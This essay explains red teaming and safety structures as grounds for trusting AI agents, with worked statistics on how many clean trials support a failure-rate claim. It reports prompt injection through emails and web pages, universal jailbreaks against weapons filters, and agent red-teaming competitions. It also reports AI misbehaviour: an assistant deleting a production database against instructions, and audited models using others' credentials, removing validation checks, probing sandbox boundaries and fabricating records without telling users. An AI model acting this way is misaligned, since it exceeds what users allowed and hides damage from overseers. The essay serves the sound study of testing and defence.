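# Adversarial testing and safety structures as grounds for trusting AI, and how fast safety research must progress

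## What counts as grounds for trusting an AI system

Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write and run software, manage databases and make purchases, where a mistake can lose money or expose private data. The engineer, customer or regulator who approves such a use needs evidence that the system will not do serious harm. One way to get it is adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people or machines deliberately search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Safety structures are the standing arrangements, beyond the training of the AI itself, that prevent, detect or limit harm. They include technical safeguards (filters, permission limits, monitors), rules for when to stop, outside audits and incident reporting.

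### Trust and trustworthiness

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) describes trust as an attitude a person holds towards a system, and trustworthiness as the property of the system that justifies that attitude. Either sometimes occurs without the other. For example, a fluent manner or a familiar brand can raise trust without changing the system.

Some philosophers have asked for more than this. Annette Baier held that trusting someone means relying on their good will, not merely on their dependable habits. For Russell Hardin, it required believing that their interests include one's own. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) discusses both accounts. A company choosing a coding tool probably does not need to decide whether an AI system could have good will. It needs something narrower, close to the idea of warranted trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which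 is trust that results from the system's actual ability to keep to a stated "contract". On this view it makes little sense to trust an AI system in general. One trusts it to do something specific, such as translate a letter or stay out of the payroll records, and that trust may be justified in one case but not the other.

The practical aim is to have as much confidence in an AI system as the evidence supports. Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that when many claims can't be checked, people are more likely to either trust or reject them blindly.

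### Reliability, with and without an opponent

Reliability is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions, expressed as a failure rate per task, request or hour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models by repeating tasks, rewording instructions, making tools time out and reordering the fields in data files. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They said they were measuring "natural variation and incidental faults", not attacks. An agent could therefore do well on all of these measures and still fail when someone repeatedly rewords a request to get past its restrictions.

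The opponent can be the AI system itself. Training can leave a system with tendencies that its developer did not intend, and a capable system may try to bypass a monitor or permission check that keeps it from finishing a task. A safeguard that works well against accidents may work poorly against a system that is searching for ways around it.

### Why nobody can check a model against its design

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters. Training adjusts these automatically, without a programmer choosing each one, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection. Further training rewards the kinds of answer and action the developer wants.

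An AI agent connects such a model to tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of five stages in which the agent takes in information, plans, acts (for example, by running code or calling an outside service), reviews the outcome, and updates its memory or its way of working. A small error early in the loop can lead to a damaging action later. The tools also give attackers a way in. The paper cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Microsoft has since patched it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text that it should treat only as material to work on.

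In a conventional program, a reviewer can often find the lines of code that deny access to a payroll folder. A language model's refusal to open the folder comes instead from a pattern spread across its parameters, which no one wrote and a reviewer can't simply read.

Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a requirement, faces the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues (2020) gave three reasons: the required behaviour is hard to state formally when a model may behave differently in the field than under test, some learned systems are hard to describe accurately in mathematical terms, and real models are usually too large for the available techniques. Proof remains impractical for the behaviour of the largest models, though engineers can sometimes apply it to the ordinary software around them. Most evidence about a model therefore has to come from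 observing its behaviour.

### Turning "this AI is safe" into a claim that a test could refute

Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely to be true. "This AI is safe" does not qualify, because almost any bad outcome is compatible with some reading of it. To make it testable, the person making the claim has to specify the system, the setting, the harm, the rate of harm, and the threat model, which is a description of who or what might cause the harm and with what access, skill and effort.

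Consider a software company that wants to hand 1,000 tasks a day to a coding agent. The agent reads files, runs programs and looks things up on the web, and the company will accept it only if it acts outside its permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The full claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | For the coding agent |
|---|---|
| System | One named version of the model, together with its instructions, tools, memory and permission settings |
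| Setting | The company's own software projects, 1,000 tasks a day, with no person watching each step |
| Harm | A completed action that the company has not authorised, whether or not damage follows |
| Rate | Fewer than 1 task in 10,000 |
| Threat model | Outsiders who can place text in web pages and code packages that the agent reads, but cannot change its instructions; also the model itself, if it acts to get round its restrictions |

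Each entry settles something that the company and the developer could otherwise argue about afterwards. For the harm entry, "permissions" has to mean what the company has allowed, not just what the agent's passwords open. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which an AI assistant from Replit, a software company, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant evidently had the technical means to delete the data but not the authorisation. The word "completed" matters because, if a safeguard blocks an unauthorised action, the system as a whole has met the claim even though the model inside it attempted the action.

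The rate is less strict than it sounds. At exactly 1 in 10,000, the agent would overstep once every ten days on average, or about 36 times a year. That may be tolerable if the typical overstep is a stray edit that someone can undo in a minute, but it plainly isn't if the typical overstep is the loss of customer records. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The two rates use different units and can't be compared directly, but the aviation target applies to a stated severity. A company using the agent would be wise to do the same by setting a second, much lower limit for irreversible actions.

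Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured failure rate depends on the test as well as the model. Even when the model stays the same, the rate changes with the elicitation (the effort testers make to bring the behaviour out), the rule for scoring a failure, the threat model and the choice of test cases. For the coding agent, a scorer who counts reading a forbidden file as a violation will report a higher rate than one who counts only changes to it.

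Kaur also sets three conditions for reasoning from a test to behaviour in use. The test needs enough trials to separate a real difference from chance. Its cases have to represent the conditions of use. And a pass has to reflect some general property of the system, not just that it learned to pass that test. A published safety score can accurately report what happened in the test even if it fails any of these conditions.

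### The argument that trust requires adversarial testing

Average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that oversteps in 1 task in 1,000, ten times the coding agent's limit, and does the worst possible damage each time would still score 0.999 out of 1. They left safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, calling violations a "tail phenomenon" that averaging obscures.

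An attacker makes matters worse because they choose the inputs. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the coding agent oversteps in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary tasks, but in half of the tasks where it meets a web page containing hostile instructions. If such pages turn up in 1 task in 100,000, the overall rate is 1.5 in 100,000, comfortably within the limit, and months of ordinary use would make the agent look excellent. If attackers then learn that the company uses this agent and plant enough pages to reach 1 task in 1,000, the overall rate rises to about 5 in 10,000, five times the limit, even though the agent hasn't changed. One hostile page every five or six days would be enough to push the rate over the limit.

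Unusual situations can have a similar effect without anyone intending harm. For example, a job might stop halfway through when the backup disk is full, and the agent might find an administrator's password in a log file. If such circumstances arise in 1 task in 50,000, a test of a few thousand ordinary tasks will most likely miss them, yet the company will encounter them about seven times a year. A model that acts against its own restrictions is a third case, since its failures would cluster where the safeguards are weakest. In all of these cases, the failures that matter are concentrated in a small part of the range of possible tasks. Ordinary sampling hardly covers that part, so testers have to search it deliberately.

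The most natural alternative form of evidence is a long record of clean use. A year without a violation would cover 365,000 tasks and provide a great deal of evidence about how the system behaves under that year's conditions. But the company would have to take the risk to learn how large it was. Attackers could also try something new the following year, and the developer might well have replaced the model by then, in which case the record would be about a different system.

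Isolation is a better answer. If the agent reads nothing that outsiders can write, and its passwords open only one project, the threat model no longer has to include outsiders and the claim becomes easier to support. Companies should often isolate agents this way. But the claim then depends on the isolation holding, and the convincing way to check that is to try to break through it, which is again adversarial testing, now aimed at the isolation.

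The argument applies only to claims about attack, rare circumstances or a system that works against its safeguards. Software that sorts holiday photographs, for example, has little need for a red team. Trust also requires attacks that a safe system would survive and an unsafe one probably would not. Kaur points out that a procedure which succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate.

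### Where the practice came from, and what it leaves undone

Adversarial testing is much older than AI. In Cold War war games, military staffs had a "red" team play the opponent to expose weaknesses in their own plans. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for staff or contractors who attack an organisation's systems with its consent. A turning point in machine learning came in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make an accurate image classifier mislabel it. This meant that a classifier with high average accuracy could still have failures that someone with the right method could produce at will. Many of the altered images also fooled other classifiers, including some trained on different data.

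*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) credits early work on adversarial testing of language models to Perez and colleagues, who used one model to generate test cases against another, and to Ganguli and colleagues, who compared red teaming across models of different sizes. It also complains that red teaming is often episodic, meaning that a team finds important weaknesses in one version of a system and then nobody tests the next version as hard. This largely explains why testing cannot be sufficient. Finding a failure also does not by itself prevent it, and even a thorough search is finite, so a clean result may mean that the system is sound or that the team did not think of the right attack.

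Safety structures can reduce some of the remaining risk. The coding agent under attack oversteps in about 5 tasks in 10,000. If the company adds a separate program that blocks 99 of every 100 unauthorised actions, the rate of completed violations falls to about 1 in 200,000 tasks, and the claim holds again although the model is no better than before. But the 99 per cent rate also applies only under stated conditions. If attackers can discover which actions the program misses, they will use those, and the calculation will no longer hold. The safeguard therefore needs adversarial testing as well.

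Other gaps concern the developer more than the machine. Brundage and colleagues observed that people do not board aeroplanes because of a manufacturer's publicity about safety; they rely on a surrounding infrastructure of technologies, norms, laws and institutions (which, as recent crashes had reminded the authors, needs constant vigilance too). Published ethics principles could not play that part for AI, in their view, because outsiders had little means of checking whether a company kept to them. Among the remedies they proposed were four institutional ones:

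- Third-party audits, in which independent assessors get secure access to private information and check the developer's claims against it.
- Red team exercises, to uncover risks that the people who built a system failed to anticipate.
- Bounties for outsiders who find safety problems or bias, modelled on the rewards that software companies pay for security flaws.
- Sharing of incidents, so that one developer's failure can inform the questions that others ask.

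A company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment while everyone else benefits, so Brundage and colleagues suggested anonymous reporting through a neutral third party. They also warned that if developers pooled their red-teaming efforts, the teams might all come to attack in the same way and produce a false sense of security. They thought having a red team could make a company's safety claims more credible only to the extent that the team's methods were effective and the company could show that it used them.

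## How to run an adversarial test

A red team's effectiveness depends a good deal on what its members decide before they attack. They choose a harm and an attacker to imitate, set limits on their access, time and budget, agree on what counts as success, and check that the test can detect the fault. Then they attack, record both the effort and the outcome, repair what they broke, and bring in new people to attack the repaired system.

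The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors. It describes red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, and reports that human experts and attack programs can still consistently draw harmful behaviour out of the most advanced systems. Any search can miss failures, so the worst behaviour a team finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Much of the procedure aims to raise that bound as far as the budget allows.

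### Harm, attacker, access and budget

A team told only to "find problems" will tend to find the easy ones. The claim about the coding agent already includes the harm and two possible opponents, outsiders and the model itself, and each opponent needs its own test. To test for attacks by outsiders, testers write hostile web pages and code packages and see what the agent does with them. To test the model itself, they give the agent ordinary work with no attacker but with obstacles, such as an expired password or a failing check, and watch whether it goes around them. Passing one test is little evidence that the agent would pass the other.

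Part of the budget is still worth keeping for an open search. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that its GPT-4o model had become so agreeable that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Bengio and colleagues cite the case as an example of evaluations that underestimate the worst a model can do.

Testers can have the same access as the attacker, or more. Equal access gives a better estimate of what that attacker would achieve. But testers have a few weeks and real attackers have as long as they like, and extra access can make up for some of the difference. A developer can explain to the testers how its safeguards work, let them attack a "helpful-only" version of the model (one without the training to refuse), or let them make small changes to the model's internal settings. An outsider may be unable to reproduce the failures found this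 way, so a report should list them separately. For the coding agent, one round might let testers only write pages and packages, and a second round might also show them the monitor's rules.

The time and money spent on a test should depend on what a real attacker could gain. If a company's customer records would sell for $50,000, a test that took one person an afternoon is weak evidence that nobody will steal them.

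Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to make all these choices when it tested filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was a non-expert who needed help with many steps. The attack they feared most was a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain. They invited 405 people, some of them experienced red teamers, to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered payments of up to $15,000 depending on how many answers they got.

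### Defining success by help to a wrongdoer

The simplest definition of a successful attack is that the model gives a harmful-looking answer. This is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of danger for weapons or cybercrime, because the answer may be wrong, too vague to act on, or no more than a quick web search would find. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model significantly helps a non-expert only if the person can reliably get accurate information (since they can't check it themselves), the model helps with the vast majority of the steps they need, and its answers are detailed and specific.

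Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make the comparison with other tools explicit. They complain that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely include a baseline showing what a motivated person could do without the model. They propose to measure harmful capability uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Their experiment has at least three arms:

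- People work on a task with search engines and other ordinary resources, but no AI.
- The AI works on the same task alone.
- People work on it with the AI.

The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the AI divided by the performance of people without it:

U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

In an invented example, 10 per cent of novices complete a task with a search engine and 30 per cent complete it when they also have the model, so U is 30/10, or 3. If the model produces pages of alarming text but still only 10 per cent succeed, U is 1 and the text made no difference to the success rate. The AI-only arm shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on what the model wrote. If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues say this case calls for the highest scrutiny, because the model has enabled someone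 to cause a harm they previously could not.

A report should give the absolute success rates as well as the ratio, U. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 gives a U of 5, while a rise from 40 in 100 to 80 gives a U of only 2, yet the second rise adds ten times as many successful wrongdoers.

Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use safe stand-in tasks and show that results on these predict results on similar ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of a minimum, that the stand-in should account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on related tasks it was not fitted to. That leaves up to three quarters unexplained, so a reassuring result on a stand-in deserves some caution. Because such studies can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting the uplift of a minor new version from its benchmark scores, and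 running human trials as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a set limit.

Few red teams can run a human trial for each attack, so most need a simpler score that approximates one. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with one from the same kind of model without safeguards, using a marking scheme that awarded points for specific details. An attack counted in full only if it drew out at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gave on all ten questions. This is much better than counting alarming answers. But because the baseline is an unguarded model rather than a person with a search engine, the score measures how much of the model's help the safeguards remove. Finding out whether that help would have been useful to a wrongdoer requires an uplift study.

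This definition gives developers an excuse, since they can dismiss almost any leak by saying the information was already on the internet. The remedy is to fix the baseline and the threshold before the test starts and to publish partial successes as well. Sharma and colleagues, for example, reported that their red teamers extracted some harmful information.

The definition of success is simpler for the coding agent, because the action is itself the harm. The tester succeeds when the agent completes an unauthorised action. Final results aren't enough to judge this, since the agent may have read the payroll folder while producing working code. Qi and colleagues recommend tracking constraint violations during the task as well as its outcome. Testers should also log blocked attempts in a separate column, since these show how much the company is relying on the safeguard that blocked them.

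### Checking that the test can find the fault

A test that finds no fault may simply be broken. To check for this, testers can also run it on a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. The model without safeguards in Anthropic's exercise can serve as one. If the questions and marking scheme don't detect harmful detail in that model's answers, they won't detect it in a safeguarded model's answers either.

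As a control for the coding agent test, the testers could prepare a version that oversteps under certain conditions and include it among the versions under test without telling the scorers. The planted fault should be about as rare and as well hidden as the one they are worried about. If the planted version deletes files in every task, catching it shows only that the scorers can spot obvious faults. The team needs to run this control to calculate how much the scorers' success in catching the fault should change anyone's mind.

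The scorer makes errors in both directions. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) list the four possible cases: a real failure caught, a real failure missed, an acceptable response scored as a failure, and an acceptable response passed. They point out that the resulting measures describe the exercise, not the system under attack. It is therefore useful to also run a version known to behave well, to see how often the scorer raises a false alarm.

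### Attacking adaptively

A fixed test runs the same list of prewritten attacks against every system. In an adaptive test, the attacker chooses each new attempt based on how the system responded to earlier ones. A fixed test takes little effort to run and is repeatable, so it is good for checking whether version 2 of a system has brought back a fault that version 1 had, but it is the wrong way to find out whether a determined person can get through. Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports this pattern for defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

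Testers need quick feedback, because a red teamer who learns the result of an attack a week later can hardly adapt. The team defending a system should also let attackers try again after each repair, because attackers will be able to respond to repairs once the system is in use.

Four kinds of attacker are available, and they are good at different things.

| Who attacks | For | Against | Use on the coding agent |
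|---|---|---|---|
| Hired experts | Invent new kinds of attack; can judge whether a result matters | Slow and expensive; a small team has a limited stock of ideas | Attacking the monitor and permission limits with full knowledge of their design |
| Automated attackers: programs that generate and vary attacks | Fast, cheap, easy to run again after each change | Tend to stay near what their makers already knew | Nightly runs against hostile pages |
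| Public competitions and bounties | Many people with different habits, paid for results | Uneven effort that is hard to measure; strangers get access | A copy of the agent with invented data, open to outsiders |
| Auditor agents: AI agents that search for misbehaviour | Build long, unusual situations and adapt them | Show that a failure can happen, not how often it will | Searching for oversteps when no outsider is involved |

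Srivastava and colleagues favour automation guided by people because they consider manual testing too slow and costly to repeat often, and sometimes inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe the best current practice as a mix of automated and manual attacks.

### The public competition of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the largest published exercise at the time, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their stated policies, for example by disclosing private records or taking a forbidden action. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated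 workplaces with simulated tools. The organisers hid the models' names and released new targets in four weekly waves. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a target.

Automated judges gave the first verdict, and AISI experts could settle appeals. This process presumably corrects wrongly rejected successes better than mistaken awards, since participants have reason to appeal only the rejections.

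More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of target at least once. The most relevant result for the coding agent is that attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions when the hostile text reached an agent through outside data, compared with 5.7 per cent when the attacker addressed it directly. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. A test in which people only chat with the coding agent would probably make it look much safer than it is.

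A buyer who wants a more secure agent can't assume that a bigger model will provide one. Zou and colleagues found some tendency for more capable models to be less vulnerable, but there were exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but quite different robustness. GPT-4.5, about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not proportionally harder to break. Extra computing time for reasoning made one Claude model slightly more robust and made a negligible difference to o3-mini.

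The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most agents broke policy on nearly all the targets within 10 to 100 tries. Because the attacks were chosen for having worked, the result applies to a well-equipped attacker rather than a typical one. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones, so two different models are not independent lines of defence. These models are now old, so the specific rates are poor evidence about agents on sale in late 2026.

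Competitions are less controlled than experiments, and this can skew comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 model entered late, which may have inflated its failure rate. Participants also choose which models to attack, so a model with a reputation for weakness could draw more or less effort than its rivals. A follow-up by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), dealt with this by giving each participant a different set of invented names for the 13 models and in effect picking the default target at random. It covered coding agents, agents that call outside tools and agents that operate a computer, and it judged attacks both on the harmful result and on whether the user remained unaware of the manipulation. A company could use the second criterion in its own tests, because an overstep that the agent's report conceals will do damage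 for longer than one that someone notices quickly.

The follow-up also switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models, so that models without that feature would not be at a disadvantage. This makes the comparison fairer but less like actual use. A company that will run its agent with reasoning on should test it that way.

### AI agents that look for misbehaviour

Competitions are suited to testing against outside attackers. When the concern is that a model will get around its own restrictions, the hard part is finding the situations in which it does so. OpenAI describes giving auditor agents considerable computing power to search for them. An auditor agent changes a task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt.

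The audits found that, even without a hostile outsider, some models used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed validation checks that were blocking their progress, tried to cross the boundary of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user. The first three would probably count as unauthorised actions under the coding agent's claim, and making up records would make any such action harder to discover.

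OpenAI uses this method alongside two others that need fewer resources. Fixed evaluations allow comparison between versions but mostly cover known faults. Observation of real use covers a wider range of tasks, but a rare failure may take a long time to appear, the monitors may miss it, and any safeguard that blocks the model hides what it would have done. Some failures are also too serious to wait for, so auditor agents can look for them in advance and check whether the safeguards would detect and contain them. When an audit exposes a gap, staff confirm the finding and turn it into a fixed evaluation for later models.

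OpenAI reports the kinds of failure but not their rates or how much searching it took to find each one, though it says it plans to share more as the work matures. If an auditor tries 50,000 variations and finds one overstep, the failure is real, but the company still does not know whether its own agent will meet such a situation weekly or never. Models may also detect that an environment is artificial. An auditor built from a similar model could miss the same problems as the model it audits, which is a reason to use human auditors as well.

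Anthropic's Petri tool works similarly. Its auditor agent builds and runs realistic situations, other models score the transcripts, and people review the most worrying ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI used Petri in a joint exercise and AISI used it in its own testing, so organizations outside Anthropic can apply the method too.

### Recording the effort as well as the outcome

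A finding that nobody broke a system means little unless we know how hard the testers tried. For the coding agent, the record should include the hours spent, the number of attempts, the computing cost, the testers' skill and access, the time to the first success, and any near misses. Bengio and colleagues add the version of the system, its environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to the risk.

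A success rate depends heavily on its denominator. In the 2025 competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent, while the rate per user session averaged 12.7 per cent. In the 2026 follow-up, participants held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 of them for judgement. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of chats, or 12.8 per cent of submissions. Both rates are correct, but someone who compares one exercise's lower rate with the other's higher one will infer a change in security that never happened. The follow-up also removed duplicate attacks before counting, which matters when prizes reward quantity.

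Hours are a better measure of testing effort than attempts in one respect, because an automated attacker can lower the success rate by adding thousands of weak attempts. But hours are harder to measure. Anthropic's "over 3,000 hours" comes from usage logs calibrated against the testers' own reports. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so even a careful record of effort can be uncertain by a factor of two.

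Rates also vary from one session to the next. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a single session's score may not be reproducible and suggest repeating the run to get a ballpark figure. A claim such as 1 in 10,000 requires an uncomfortably large number of repetitions.

### Repairing the system and attacking it again

The first step after a successful attack is to find out why it worked. One report in Anthropic's exercise seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. Investigation showed that the filter had correctly flagged the content, but an error elsewhere in the system let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) reach the participant. Retraining the filter would not have fixed that error. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teams should attack the surrounding software as well as the filters.

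If a web page misleads the coding agent, the company can block that page in a minute, but the next attacker will write another. Narrow repairs like this are fine as a stopgap. A broader repair is to remove the permission that the attack exploited, which reduces the agent's usefulness more but also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Constitutional Classifiers and their successor give an unusually complete public record of attack, repair and retest. The original system used one filter on what the user wrote and another on what the model answered. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the 3,000 hours of attack, nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and nobody matched its detail on more than six. But this prototype refused too many requests for practical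 use. Anthropic then trained a more permissive version, which refused over 95 per cent of a set of attacks reserved for testing, compared with 14 per cent without the filters. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. The evidence from thousands of hours of human attack therefore applies to one version, and the evidence of tolerable refusal rates and computing demands to another. A later summary, Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

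Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by attacking a system of the original design again. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. Red teamers found 13, four of which worked on all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work. A one-day exercise would quite possibly have found none.

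The attacks also made the model less accurate, which reduces the help a wrongdoer gets. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and to 49 per cent under another. But because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Their main repair was a filter that checks the model's answer together with the request that prompted it, whereas the old answer filter saw only the answer. The new filter let fewer attacks through but took 50% more compute to run. They then reduced the compute by screening every exchange with a lighter filter and sending only suspicious ones to the heavier filter. Because the first filter doesn't refuse anything itself, it can be set to flag too much rather than too little. In the final version, the first filter is a small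 calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute and tends to make different mistakes from a separate filter. Human testers attacked the system at each stage.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost of the filters (original design = 100) | Requests refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
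| Filter that reads request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is large and clear, but the improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. The final system refused 0.05 per cent of requests, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 per cent reported for the earlier system, a fall of almost nine tenths. The fall is only about a third if the comparison is with their own measurement of the original design, 0.073 per cent. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

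The security gain from the first row to the later ones is probably real, but counts as small as 1, 2 and 5 make the later rows hard to tell apart. The filters also guarded different Claude models at different stages, and the questions and payments changed partway through. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little, because earlier work found that the filters largely determine how robust the system is.

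In the bounty, red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the final version resists attackers like them. But the bounty had also found no universal jailbreak in the two-filter version, and expert red teamers working outside the bounty then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The best argument for using fresh testers after a repair is that the repair team has usually learned from the people who attacked the first version. Those people are still useful because they know where it was weak and can quickly check whether the repair works. Their old attacks belong in a fixed test for the same purpose. When Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges, they used only exchanges from red teamers whose work had never been used to train the filters. Holding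 back all of a person's attacks, rather than just some, prevents a filter from scoring well because it has learned that person's habits. A company with a small budget can do something similar by keeping one expert away from the project until the repairs are finished.

The cycle starts again when the system changes. Bengio and colleagues divide the work among three parties. The developer of a model attacks it before release. Whoever builds an agent on the model keeps attacking the agent as its abilities grow. The organisation that uses the agent tests its own tools and connections, including what happens if an attacker has taken over one of them. The seller of the coding agent has never seen the buyer's payroll folder, and nobody outside the buyer's company will know to test again when an administrator gives the agent a new password. But the buyer may neglect its own tests because it assumes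 that the seller has tested everything.

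## How much a test result proves

Suppose the testers run the coding agent through 520 tasks and it never acts outside its permissions. (AdvBench, one of the most widely cited public sets of harmful requests, also has 520 items.) A short calculation shows that this result barely supports the company's limit of 1 overstep in 10,000 tasks.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent oversteps in any one task. It completes a single task cleanly with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another, it completes n tasks cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent with a high p would rarely manage that. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

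(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. The result is known as the rule of three. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 520 clean tasks, the exact bound is 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. An agent with that failure rate would overstep nearly six times a day at the company's workload, more than 50 times as often as the company allows.

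Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, which is a month of the agent's ordinary work. A looser claim takes far fewer. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule to calculate that showing that damage occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of runs takes a few hundred runs per condition.

The 95 per cent figure means that an agent at the limit or worse would get through the test cleanly at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the agent tested has a 95 per cent chance of being within the limit.

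A good agent can also fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the company allows, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 tasks without an overstep. Even at 1 in 100,000 it would fail about one time in four. The company could permit one overstep, but then it needs about 47,000 tasks for the same bound, and about 63,000 if it permits two. *CORE-RL* (2026) treats the same problem with a 5 per cent failure limit at 90 per cent confidence. About 45 runs without a failure are enough, but the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. The company has to choose the number of tasks in advance. If it keeps testing after each failure until the bound looks acceptable, the chance of passing a bad agent will be higher than 5 per cent.

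### From a bound to a change in belief

The rule of three is based only on how an unsafe system would perform. How much a result should change anyone's mind also depends on how a safe system would perform, and the likelihood ratio includes both. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. The odds after the test that the system is unsafe are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

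Kaur compares an unsafe system that does harm at rate p_u with a safe one that does harm at a lower rate, p_s. For n clean trials the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Suppose a rate of 1 in 10,000 is unsafe for the coding agent and half that rate, 1 in 20,000, is safe. After 520 clean tasks, Λ is 0.974. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would lower the chance of the unsafe one from 50 per cent to 49.3 per cent. After 30,000 clean tasks, Λ is 0.22 and the chance is 18 per cent.

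Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen target, τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u × (1 − r)]

Here r is the safe rate divided by the unsafe one. Kaur mostly sets it to one half, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50 per cent reduction in harm. That gives these sample sizes:

| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
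|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave an unsafe system under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

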